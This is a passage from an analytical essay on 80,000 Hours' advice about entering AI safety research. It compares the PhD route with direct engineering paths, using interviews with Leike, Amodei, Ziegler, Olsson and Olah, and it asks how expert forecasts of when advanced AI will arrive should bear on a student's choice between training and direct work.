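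Leike also discouraged people from doing safety research alone. He said that those who tried early on to become independent researchers tended not to be very successful, and that they would do better to train through an established route. He was probably in a position to notice this pattern, but it is hard to interpret. People whom universities and laboratories have turned down are more likely to work alone, so some of them might have struggled anywhere.

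Amodei was more encouraging about studying alone. He thought a 17-year-old with no formal education could learn a lot at home by reading papers and reimplementing the models in them. The main expense would be a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train neural networks, which cost about $1,000. He had even considered buying them for teenagers who could not afford one. But he added that researchers tell each other many things that are hard to put into a paper. Because so few people had published on safety, a newcomer also needed either original ideas or a close working relationship with someone who had them. So the two roughly agreed that a person could learn machine learning alone but would find it much harder to do good safety research that way.

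### How to find out whether research suits you

Leike said that he agreed with Amodei on almost everything and would have answered only one question differently. Wiblin had asked Amodei how people could find out early whether they were suited to the work. Amodei advised them to implement a model from a recent machine learning paper, such as DeepMind's 2013 paper on deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, and try to get it working quickly. Beginners could start from someone else's code and try to improve it. He thought that how someone did at this predicted fairly well how they would do in graduate school and on OpenAI's test for applicants. He also said that anyone who found the process painful would not enjoy the research, because implementing models would be more than half of the job.

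Leike would have put more weight on other parts of research. He looked for people who became obsessed with puzzles, caught themselves thinking about open questions in their spare time, and could explain a new idea clearly. He advised students to find out whether they were like this by doing a research project with a supervisor, at university or during an internship.

How their laboratories divided the work probably explains much of the disagreement. At DeepMind, research engineers did much of the implementation, which left scientists more time for conceptual questions. Leike spent his days reading papers, sitting in meetings, planning what to work on next and talking to the engineers. His test therefore suits a future research scientist at a laboratory organised like DeepMind, while Amodei's suits someone who will write and debug a lot of code.

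Amodei's test is also much easier to start, since anyone with a computer can begin it this week, while Leike's requires a supervisor. But it can mislead, because someone who reproduces results quickly may have no ideas for new research, and a good theorist may be slow at writing code. Leike did not want such theorists to give up. For experimental work, he thought a candidate needed to know things like what an eigenvector is and what the central limit theorem states, but usually did not need to be good at proving theorems. Theoretical work required much stronger mathematics.

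### How much weight the advice deserves

Amodei and Leike knew first-hand what their laboratories looked for, so they were about the best sources on that subject. They were also both recruiting. Amodei ended by inviting applications to OpenAI, and Leike told listeners who were really good at machine learning to come and work with him. Neither hid this, and Amodei recommended DeepMind's team as well as his own. But an employer benefits from having more trained applicants to choose from, while those it rejects have spent their own time and money on training. Neither man told listeners how many people applied and how many were hired, which they needed to know.

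The agreement between Leike and Amodei is also weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be, because they had written a paper together, their laboratories were collaborating, and both laboratories concentrated on reinforcement learning. Amodei had come from biophysics. Leike had followed the path he recommended, but he said his entry into DeepMind was unusual because the safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

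80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed leaders at 17 organisations, mostly in August of that year. Asked how much their organisations were held back on a scale from 0 to 4, they gave a lack of talent 2.5 and a lack of funding 1.2. They also estimated that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more good, against 28% for doubling their money. These answers support the view that people were scarcer than money, but give less support to the emphasis on machine learning. It came joint fifth among the skills the organisations needed, level with operations and behind good judgement, general research, management and policy expertise. OpenAI and DeepMind were not among the organisations listed, so the survey does not contradict what Amodei and Leike said about their own teams. 80,000 Hours also cautioned that many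 respondents had probably answered quickly and from instinct.

By November 2018, 80,000 Hours had accepted part of the blame for confusion about the talent shortage. Its article *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* explains that a field usually lacks people with specific skills and rarely lacks "talent" in general. Leike's claim still holds up fairly well, because he had named the skill he was short of. But a listener who remembered only that AI safety was talent constrained could easily have concluded that any bright graduate was in demand. *The career and the community* (2019), a blog post on effective altruism, argues that the phrase misled many talented people, especially recent graduates, who then could not find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned. The post does not give a number, and it covers the whole movement, not only AI safety.

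Hiring requirements could also change before a student finished the PhD. Someone who heard Leike in March 2018 and started a five-year American PhD in the autumn of 2019 would have graduated in 2024. In 2023 Leike, by then head of alignment at OpenAI, returned to the podcast and said that his new team did not require a PhD even of research scientists, and hardly distinguished them from research engineers, since everyone wrote code and ran experiments. He suggested that people from other technical fields might spend six months reimplementing machine learning papers, which was similar to Amodei's advice in 2017. Part of the change came from Leike's change of employer, since Amodei had already said in 2017 that OpenAI did not care much about the degree. Leike still wanted people who were very good at machine learning, so a 2024 graduate would have had useful skills but would not have needed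 the degree to apply to his team.

Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which Leike also joined. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, an undated page for job applicants, about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine learning experience before joining. The page does not give the subjects of the PhDs or separate figures for people who lead research. At least one of the company's job advertisements still asked for a master's degree or a PhD.

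## Which routes without a PhD did 80,000 Hours promote?

By autumn 2018, 80,000 Hours had covered the PhD route at length, but Wiblin thought people were much less clear about how to get a useful AI safety research job without finishing a PhD. On 2 November he published *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a long interview with two engineers who had each left a PhD, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI and Catherine Olsson of Google Brain. The episode presented Ziegler's career as a fast path that many others might be able to follow, and Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to accompany it.

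### How Ziegler got his job

Ziegler studied computer science at MIT. Towards the end of his degree he became convinced that AI would probably have a huge impact on the world, and he applied to several top PhD programmes in machine learning. Stanford accepted him, although he had almost no experience of the subject. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, where he had helped to prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data.

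He went on leave after two weeks. He had realised how much he would have to learn before he could produce useful research. More importantly, he had no safety research idea of his own that he thought would make a big difference. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, gave him another reason to stop and think. He took a couple of months off, helped a little with a project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and decided that he liked building things enough to try for a job as a research engineer.

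In January 2018 Ziegler asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty key papers on deep reinforcement learning, compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler and a housemate did this full time for about six weeks. They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, according to Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). They spent perhaps an hour and a half reading each paper separately and half an hour discussing it.

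The programming mattered more. They wrote their own versions of a handful of the algorithms, including deep Q-learning, which Amodei had suggested to podcast listeners as a test. They tried each one first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, then on harder ones, such as Atari games. Each algorithm took them two to ten days, and in some weeks they worked 12 hours a day.

They spent much of that time finding out why a program was not learning. They could not get their version of one algorithm to score close to OpenAI's published version. When they compared the two programs in detail, they found that small differences in how each prepared the game's images mattered more than the bugs in their code. They lost another week because a quirk of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, had silently stopped part of their program from learning.

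All this was good practice for OpenAI's interview, in which candidates had to write reinforcement learning code quickly and get it to work. Ziegler received offers from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He chose OpenAI and started in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer.

The six weeks were only the last stage of his preparation. About four months passed between his decision and his first day at work, and he had been programming for years. But the PhD he left might have taken six years, so he saved a lot of time.

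### How Olsson got hers

Olsson earned a double degree at MIT, in computer science and in brain and cognitive science, then began a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She left after three years with a master's degree. For a long time she didn't know why she was unhappy, since she had a good lab, a good project and the skills she needed. She later attributed her unhappiness to working mostly alone, waiting a long time for results, and having no particular goal.

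In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask if he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project to do in her afternoons and evenings, and it went well. She moved to San Francisco before she had a firm offer, and OpenAI then hired her as a software engineer. She worked on Universe, the game platform that Amodei had described to Wiblin, and on a way to measure the progress of programs learning to play the computer game Dota 2.

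By the time of the interview she was at Google Brain, where her team studied *adversarial examples*. These are inputs altered very slightly, such as a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels, so that a program mislabels them but a person would not. She barely knew TensorFlow when she arrived and learned it on the job.

### Why they thought an engineer could skip the degree

Some safety problems had reached the stage where they mainly needed good code. OpenAI's safety team, which had about six people, was advertising for a software engineer and did not require machine learning experience. The work included building a website to collect training data from people and making experiments run faster. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. He took over some of that work, which gave two of the team's research scientists, Paul Christiano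 and Geoffrey Irving, more time to think about their ideas. He also believed that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least six months. If so, he was adding to the research rather than filling a place that someone equally good would have taken.

Olsson gave adversarial examples as another case. Researchers in that area agreed on the questions and how to answer them, so a competent engineer who could read papers could contribute without first finding a new direction. Other safety questions had no agreed method, and she did not think a software engineer could simply start working on those. She said the path might be shorter than listeners thought, "at least right now, in 2018", and she expected different problems to need different people as the field developed.

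Both guests also thought that a PhD goes badly for someone who starts it without a goal. Olsson compared a university to a hackerspace, a shared workshop where people with a project can make good use of the equipment, but just plugging parts together will produce nothing. She had tried to follow all the usual advice about reading papers, choosing a supervisor and publishing at good conferences, but found it little help without a goal. She suggested that people spend some time between their first degree and a PhD on work that nobody has broken into steps for them, to learn how they keep themselves going.

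That is partly an argument for delaying the PhD. Olsson still recommended the degree to people who needed to work for a long time under someone with very good research judgement, and Ziegler recommended it to people with their own research questions. Both also thought it could make sense to do a PhD on something unrelated before moving into safety, because it is hard to learn how to do research in a field with so few established methods. Christiano had done this with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and Leike had given much the same advice.

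Olsson's broadest point was that "AI safety" covers several fields. Ziegler's team trained systems on human feedback. People at MIRI proved theorems in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Her own team studied whether systems had learned what their designers intended. Somebody who wants "a career in AI safety" therefore doesn't yet know what to study. When Ziegler said he had joined OpenAI's safety team because its approach seemed the most promising, she asked him what it was an approach to. He agreed this was the right question, but added that an engineer can rely on other people's ideas to some extent. He had to judge which team was doing the most valuable work, but didn't have to invent its research programme.

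She found it more useful to think about skills than about job titles, and divided the work into four kinds:

| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Building a dashboard on which researchers can follow their experiments |
| Machine learning implementation | Turning an idea for an algorithm into code, or finding out why the code does not learn |
| Research direction | Choosing which problems and approaches are worth pursuing |
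| Theory | Proving limits on how well a system can learn |

A research engineer needed mostly the second skill, with some of the first and a little of the third. The AI researcher Adam Gleave uses the same four categories in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*. He thinks a strong software engineer can usually learn implementation, though it takes some time to get used to. Research direction and theory tend to take much longer, and people learn them by working with experienced researchers in a PhD programme or an industrial laboratory. If Gleave is right, Ziegler's six weeks replaced the part of a PhD that teaches implementation, and he still had to learn the rest. Ziegler himself said he was mostly implementing other people's ideas and hoped to develop his own research agenda later.

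### Olsson's written guide

In her guide, Olsson separated two kinds of job. The first was engineering work on safety teams that required no machine learning. Applicants needed a degree in computer science or another technical subject, or comparable experience, and had to be good enough to pass a software engineering interview at Google. They also needed an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Readers who met these conditions could apply at once. She listed openings at OpenAI, MIRI and Ought, a small research organisation that ran experiments on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

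The other jobs, at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Berkeley, required some practice implementing machine learning algorithms. Readers who met the same conditions might gain this in a few months. Olsson advised them to begin by reading two blog posts about how frustrating the work can be, and then to take an introductory online course for a few hours a week. People with jobs might be able to learn the basics at work, for example by asking their manager to let them spend 20% of their time seeing whether machine learning could improve one of the company's products.

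The next stage was much like Ziegler's. The reader would pick a subfield that mattered to a laboratory they wanted to join, read a few dozen of its main papers and reimplement a few of the basic algorithms. Olsson expected this to take at least 200 focused hours, and probably more for people with less experience. That is five weeks at 40 hours a week, or about five months at ten. The reader did not need to do original research or concentrate on safety at this point, and she thought well-known algorithms were probably better to learn from.

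She strongly encouraged readers to email their study plan to the team they hoped to join before starting it. In the interview she predicted that the team would often tell them to cut half of it. She had seen many people put off by reading lists of a dozen books, and others who read a great deal without becoming prepared for any particular job. She advised readers to replace aims like "learn reinforcement learning" with ones they could check, such as getting a particular algorithm to play Atari games.

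It is less clear how long it takes to find out whether one likes the work. Ziegler thought a couple of days trying to replicate a paper would show whether the work was unbearable. Olsson warned that the test was not quick. She had seen an engineer at OpenAI take a month to get all the bugs out of one algorithm, and she did not think anyone would learn much from the odd weekend. Someone who gives up after a bad weekend may therefore be giving up too early.

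For people who had to leave their jobs to study but lacked the savings, Olsson suggested a grant from the Effective Altruism Grants programme, which funded such career changes but was closed at the time. Readers who could not get a safety job could look for another job that taught relevant skills, or apply for a one-year residency at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber or Microsoft. Olsson warned that ordinary research engineering jobs at the large laboratories were likely to be more competitive than those on safety teams. She also told Wiblin that just working at an important organisation and caring about safety was not a plan for having an impact.

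The guide became one of 80,000 Hours' main recommendations on the subject. The organisation's topic archive, *AI safety technical research*, lists it first among the selected highlights, ahead of Leike's syllabus. According to *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), many software engineers also asked Carey how to leave their jobs for safety engineering. Carey was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours. His advice included a caution that replications of existing papers help to fill a CV but are otherwise not of much interest. Ziegler agreed with Carey's advice and added that, besides replicating one paper fully, people might roughly reimplement several others without trying to match the original results.

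### Chris Olah, who had no degree at all

In August 2021, 80,000 Hours released an interview with Chris Olah, who had skipped even more of the usual path. He had led OpenAI's work on *interpretability*, which means working out what happens inside a neural network, and had recently left with some colleagues to help start a new laboratory. Olah had started university, contrary to Amodei's account in 2017, but dropped out to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs.

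In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 $100,000 to work on projects of their own. He told Wiblin, in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), that the approval had mattered more to him than the money, because the adults in his life stopped objecting once someone had given him an award. He spent about a year on 3D printers and then turned to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks in Toronto, treated him more or less as a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah also spent a week writing an email to Yoshua Bengio, who ran the Montreal group that Amodei had recommended, and was offered a PhD place, which he did not take up. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship there, which lasted two years.

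Olah had no degree, but he had long training from experienced researchers, which Leike and Gleave thought was the main thing a PhD provides. He split research ability into taste, which is choosing good problems, and technique. Taste develops slowly because a researcher normally has to finish a project to learn whether it was a good idea. Olah suggested listing possible problems and asking a mentor to rate each one from one to ten. For technique, he recommended programming side by side with someone already good at it, so both methods require access to a more skilled person.

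In its notes for the episode, 80,000 Hours asked whether more people should skip university or whether that would be foolhardy. Olah thought that almost everyone who emailed him about this should go, since most people struggle to work hard for long without outside pressure. The exceptions were people who had already completed a large project on their own initiative and could afford to support themselves. He also mentioned two drawbacks he had not appreciated when he made his own choice. Nearly all American work visas require a degree, so he had to use one for people of "extraordinary ability", and he missed out on many of the friendships and relationships that students find easily. He thought it had been easier to enter the field when he did, because it was much smaller.

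### The demand for engineers in 2021

The case for engineers grew stronger after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. In autumn 2021, Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, explained why in a post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). Before GPT-3, safety researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong with very capable systems. Now, he argued, they could look for some of the same problems in a real system and test solutions. These experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had the skills to write it. Jones said a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other organisations had told him the same.

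He also thought that the distinction between engineers and researchers was disappearing. Researchers used to build a rough prototype and give it to an engineer to tidy up, but with large models, even the prototype took serious engineering. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers, and one of the purest researchers at Anthropic had just spent a week rewriting the software that lets programs communicate with each other.

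Jones's test for readers was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He told those who could to apply at once. This is a high bar. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining, and Jones said in a later comment that the company was looking for "very, very good software engineers". He estimated that someone who knew the necessary mathematics could learn the machine learning in a few months of full-time work. He had meant to write a second post for people who could not yet pass the test, but found the subject much harder than he had expected.

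In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide. Citing Jones, it said that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018. It also told readers that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. Olsson's limit of "right now, in 2018" proved too cautious, at least for the next few years.

### How many people could do the same?

In 2018, Wiblin asked his guests what fraction of software developers could move into roles like theirs. Olsson said she would "go out on a limb" and say most. She thought machine learning was frustrating but not that hard, and that finding the time and money to retrain was the larger obstacle for many people. Ziegler was more cautious. He didn't know whether others could do it as fast as he had, because he didn't think many people had tried, and he expected it to take somewhat longer by default. His own knowledge had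 still been shaky after the six weeks, and he had got through the interviews without a good grasp of some of the basics. In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris left out his doubts and wrote that both guests expected that others could replicate his path.

Neither guest had counted how many people tried this route and failed. A developer thinking of leaving a job needs to know what share of similar people get hired after preparing this way, and interviews with two people who succeeded can't show that. Wiblin said they ought to consider the full range of people who had taken this route, not only the top, and he later asked for stories of failure. Ziegler recalled a couple of smart people and good engineers who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too much of a pain. One of them went to work for MIRI. Olsson described people whose plans were too vague. Neither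 described anyone who had prepared well, applied to several teams and got no offer, which is the outcome a cautious listener would most want to hear about.

Ziegler also had unusual advantages. He had good research experience, although in another subject, and Stanford had already chosen him from a strong field of applicants. The head of the team he wanted to join told him what to study. He had a housemate to work with and could afford to spend months without a salary, and he described himself as lucky and privileged. His case is therefore much better evidence about people who could get into a top PhD programme than about software developers in general. Olsson had known someone at OpenAI and happened to write to him when it needed people like her. She told listeners who were struggling that their problem might be bad timing rather than a lack of ability.

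The comments below *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* give some idea of the people the podcast did not interview. Anthropic had rejected one reader for a research position five minutes before he or she commented. A self-taught web programmer described four frustrating years of looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. Others could not move to the Bay Area, and Jones confirmed that Anthropic required people to work in person. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had about 500 applicants for the 30 places on its machine learning training programme, an acceptance rate of about 6%. It told applicants that many of those it rejected seemed very promising and competent. The rate is for a course rather than for jobs, and some applicants were probably less experienced than Olsson's intended readers, but it suggests that by 2021 plenty of people wanted to make the move and training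 places were scarce.

Even so, the attempt could make sense at low odds. Suppose someone would otherwise spend six years on a PhD and then take the same job. Trying Ziegler's route first takes six weeks and saves six years if it works, so judged by time alone it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 6 ÷ 312, or about 2%. If the preparation and applications take six months, the figure rises to about 8%. This comparison is biased towards the faster route, because a PhD can also produce useful research and lead to jobs that an engineer would find harder to get. It also doesn't apply to a working developer who never planned to do a PhD, and who would give up several months' salary, and perhaps a good job, for a chance of success that nobody had measured.

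## What did the advice assume about when advanced AI would arrive?

Ziegler prepared for OpenAI in six weeks, while the usual American route meant five or six years on the PhD alone. The longer route makes sense only if there is still useful safety research to do at the end of it, so the choice depends partly on the reader's *timeline*, their estimate of when AI of a given level will arrive. 80,000 Hours staff mostly repeated wide ranges from expert surveys, and did not write that they expected advanced AI to be a long way off. In 2017 Wiblin told readers that it was worth starting work in case human-level AI came within 10 to 20 years.

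### The dates 80,000 Hours gave

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours wrote that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligent machines "sometime during this century". That range covers a student's whole career and several decades after it, so a student can't plan much around it.

Wiblin was more precise in the 2017 version of the problem profile. He cited a survey sent to the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, of whom 29 replied. More than half of those who replied thought there was a greater than 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2050, and a greater than 10% chance by 2024. The term was defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

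Wiblin used these surveys to answer people who thought safety research was premature. He put the chance that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years (roughly 2027 to 2037) at perhaps 10%, and thought the research was worth starting in case it did. His other argument, that a solution might need a series of insights, held even if AI was at least 50 years away. Both arguments are about when the field should begin, so they don't show whether a student should spend the next six years training.

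The PhD review is vaguer. In it, 80,000 Hours called machine learning one of the most important fields to understand "for the coming decades" and said that software might "eventually" become more capable than humans at most tasks. The review was more definite about pay, which Batty expected to stay high for the next decade. Someone who read the review as an undergraduate and then did a PhD would have been a student for most of that decade.

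### What the podcast guests said

Amodei gave no date for the arrival of AGI when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2017. He said that AGI would definitely happen eventually, that it was still "relatively early in the game", and that he wanted to keep doing research until then, "whenever that is".

Amodei and Wiblin discussed whether it would be better for AGI to come later. Amodei thought more time was good if safety was the only consideration, but that researchers might not be able to solve some of the hardest problems until the last couple of years before AGI. In that case a delay would only postpone the rush. Wiblin compared this to someone who is going to write an essay the night before the deadline, whenever the deadline is. Neither of them applied this to career planning, but it matters there too. If the most important work comes at the end, the most useful people will be those who are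 fully trained by then, and a long PhD does little harm as long as the student finishes in time. But if the work has to build up over decades, as Wiblin suggested in the profile, every year of delay in starting it does some harm.

Paul Christiano, Amodei's colleague on OpenAI's safety team, came closer to giving a date. In his first 80,000 Hours interview, released in October 2018, he said he thought there was a reasonable chance that AI could replace people in the great majority of economically useful work within 20 years, but no compelling evidence that it would happen that soon. He described his research as working out what would be needed to build safe systems in five, ten or twenty years. In the episode notes, 80,000 Hours promised a discussion of which decade would make human labour obsolete and how this should affect the listener's savings plan, but did not mention plans for training.

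Christiano also thought that working on the problem early would show how hard it was, and that if it needed a drastic political response, people should find out as soon as possible. This is a reason to start research immediately, whenever advanced AI might arrive. But he thought safety researchers didn't have to choose long in advance which organisation to join, because they could move to the most dangerous projects as those projects got closer to succeeding. That favours general skills of the kind a PhD teaches.

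Christiano had not changed his mind much a year later. Wiblin and Harris (2019) published a second interview with him that August, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. According to a copy of the transcript on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, he said there had been no big surprises in AI progress. He said that what he had seen was consistent with the worry that people would develop AI very quickly, but also with the possibility that it would take "a very, very long time".

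In the May 2020 podcast episode *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez discussed his work on the OpenAI team that studied trends in the field. He and his colleagues had found that companies were using about 300,000 times as much computation to train the best systems as they had in 2012. Better algorithms had also made training for the same tasks about 25 times more efficient. These figures showed that the inputs to AI were growing extremely fast, but not how much more was needed for AGI. The interview highlights chosen by 80,000 Hours contain no date for AGI, and Hernandez described AI progress as one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure.

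### The forecasts in circulation

The best-known forecast of the period came from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports some of the results, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a fuller account. The survey also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but with a stricter definition, under which machines without help had to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

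The organisers expected the wording of the questions to affect the answers, so they varied it. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the others how likely it was within a given number of years. Some respondents got the question directly, while others first estimated when machines could do particular jobs, and then when they could do all jobs. The table shows the median answers, counted in years from 2016.

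| What machines can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (asked directly) | 15 years | 40 years | 10% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 25 years | 50 years | 1% |
| Every human occupation | 50 years | 90 years | 0.01% |

The first and last rows contradict each other. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast for every task should not be earlier than the forecast for every occupation, but it is 50 years earlier. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 40 years, while those who were asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

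AI Impacts also found large differences between groups. In a combined forecast, which is roughly an average, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. More than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, and many therefore did not know how divided their field was.

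In May 2016, the year before it began funding 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy had made its own estimate. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This could come before human-level AI, for example if a system greatly sped up scientific research but could not do most other jobs. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a very thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

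Karnofsky gave surveys little weight, because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff without breaking the question into parts. The results might be too optimistic because enthusiasts were more likely to reply, or too pessimistic because respondents overlooked how quickly money and people were entering the field. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, though he warned that they were friends of his, early in their careers and not a representative sample. Amodei had therefore helped inform a published forecast a year before he told Wiblin "whenever that is", but Karnofsky does not say what Amodei's own estimate was.

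Other experts thought all this was far too early. Karnofsky quotes the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

These forecasts agree more closely on the chance of advanced AI within about 20 years than on the median date. Wiblin, Karnofsky and the respondents whom AI Impacts asked directly all put that chance at roughly 10%, although Karnofsky meant this as a minimum and his definition was easier to meet. These estimates were not independent, since Wiblin and Karnofsky had both looked at the older survey. The most an adviser in 2017 could reasonably have told students was that advanced AI would probably take decades but had a real chance of coming much sooner.

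### One student's calendar

An American student who read the PhD review in June 2017, at the end of their second year at university, would have applied to PhD programmes in late 2018, graduated in 2019 and started a PhD that autumn. If the PhD took the usual five or six years, they would have finished in 2024 or 2025. A one-year master's degree followed by a four-year British PhD would also have ended in 2024.

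OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, around the end of the student's first year, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models familiar to the public, in November 2022, early in the fourth year. Neither came close to the definitions in the surveys, but the field changed a great deal before the student finished. GPT-3 came early enough to affect the choice of thesis, since American students spend much of the first two years on classes. A student who had followed Batty's advice to study deep learning would also have had the right background, because GPT-3 is a large neural network. By the time ChatGPT came out, changing topic would have been harder.

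In the survey that Wiblin cited in the profile, more than half of respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2024. If they were right, there was at least a 10% chance that the student would graduate too late to help prepare for it. Wiblin himself thought the chance would reach 10% later, between 2027 and 2037. He had some support for this, since Karnofsky reports that the median answer was 2024 but the mean was 2034.

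The table below compares our student with a classmate who graduated in 2019 and went straight into a safety team as an engineer. It shows how many years of full-time work each would have before human-level AI arrived, using three of the dates in these forecasts.

| Arrival of human-level AI | After a PhD | Straight to work in 2019 | Years lost to the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, the start of Wiblin's fast scenario | 2–3 years | 8 years | 63–75% |
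| 2037, the end of his fast scenario | 12–13 years | 18 years | 28–33% |
| About 2057, the survey's median when asked directly | 32–33 years | 38 years | 13–16% |

The PhD takes up most of the available time if AI arrives in 2027, but only a small part if it arrives in 2057, in which case a modest gain in skill would make up for the lost time. The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because PhD students also do research. It also assumes that the classmate could get such a job in 2019, which few graduates could, and that human-level AI arrives all at once. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, in which case a researcher who graduated a little late would still have work to do.

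### Did the advice depend on long timelines?

The advice arguably assumed that advanced AI was still many years away. Most of the benefit of a PhD comes after the student finishes. If Batty was right about dropping out, a student who had to stop in year four would have little to show for it. Useful safety work could also start late. Under Leike's plan of building skills first and working on safety later, our student would have turned to safety sometime between 2022 and 2024. Someone who expected human-level AI by 2025 would be unlikely to recommend this plan to people who wanted to make it safe.

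The PhD plan, however, required only that AI stay below human level until the mid-2020s, and preferably for some years after that, rather than until 2050. In 2017 almost everyone accepted this weaker assumption. Even the respondents who gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 left a 90% chance that the student would finish in time. Someone could therefore have had what then counted as short timelines, such as a 50% chance by 2035, and still have recommended a PhD.

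In 2017 and 2018, the laboratories also usually wanted a PhD from anyone who was going to lead research. Students who wanted that role usually needed the degree even if they expected AI to arrive soon, though they could instead become engineers, as Ziegler did.

Students could also change their plans along the way. Amodei and Leike both told listeners that laboratories hired some people partway through a PhD. This contradicts Batty's warning about dropping out, at least for students whom a laboratory wanted. Those students could have left early when progress sped up, so the PhD was less of a six-year commitment than it looked. That only helps if there is some warning, though, and a student could not have reacted to a sudden jump in progress by leaving a PhD. 80,000 Hours discussed how often technologies improve in such jumps when it interviewed Katja Grace about forecasting. Explosives, for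 example, changed little in power for thousands of years and then, with nuclear weapons, became thousands of times more powerful within a few years.

People also defend the advice, less convincingly, by saying that someone with machine learning skills could fall back on a well-paid job whatever happened to AI. Such a job would mean the years of study weren't wasted, but it does little for a reader who started the PhD to reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the catastrophe comes before they are ready.

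The advice on machine learning looks more like 80,000 Hours' general view of career capital applied to a new field than the result of a belief in long timelines. In November 2017, 80,000 Hours encouraged its readers to apply to graduate school in general, and Batty suggested an economics PhD to readers who cared more about global poverty, where no event threatens to make the work too late. If so, the staff could have reached the same recommendation without assuming that AI was far away, or thinking much about when it would arrive.

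That would be a more serious criticism, because the date was part of their argument. Wiblin's profile gave the fast scenario as a reason to start work immediately, and a long PhD helps least in that scenario. If human-level AI had been coming in 2027, the few people already in the field and those who could join them within a few years would have had to do most of the work. By Wiblin's argument about fire insurance, some newcomers should have planned for the fast scenario even though it was unlikely, while the rest trained for the slower ones.

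Some people went straight to work, and 80,000 Hours encouraged more of them to from 2018 onwards. But the reasons Ziegler and Olsson gave concerned the kind of work available and the kind of person it suited. In the same year, Leike told listeners that too many people were trying to get into safety research quickly. He may have been right about most of them, but whether someone is moving too quickly depends on how much time is left before advanced AI arrives.

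### No rule for deciding

Readers needed to know how a change in their timeline should change their choice between training and direct work, but Batty's review, Leike's syllabus and Olsson's guide have no rule for this. 80,000 Hours published a lot of career strategy advice before 2022 and may have answered the question in another article, but its main pages on entering technical research did not. In the notes to one podcast episode about forecasting, 80,000 Hours lists the related questions of how much people can ever influence things that will happen in 20 years and whether anybody has really tried.

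The closest the advice came to a rule was in the November 2017 post on graduate school, which discounted later work by 8% a year. At that rate, a year's work is worth half as much if it comes a little over eight years later. If the only reason to hurry were the chance that human-level AI would arrive first, a 50% chance within 40 years would justify a discount of about 1.7% a year, and a 10% chance within 20 years about 0.5%, assuming the chance is the same every year. So the staff were already using a higher rate than the AI forecasts alone supported, and they still encouraged people to apply. But the rate was for graduate study in general, and the model included no guidance for readers who thought AI was closer than the surveys suggested.

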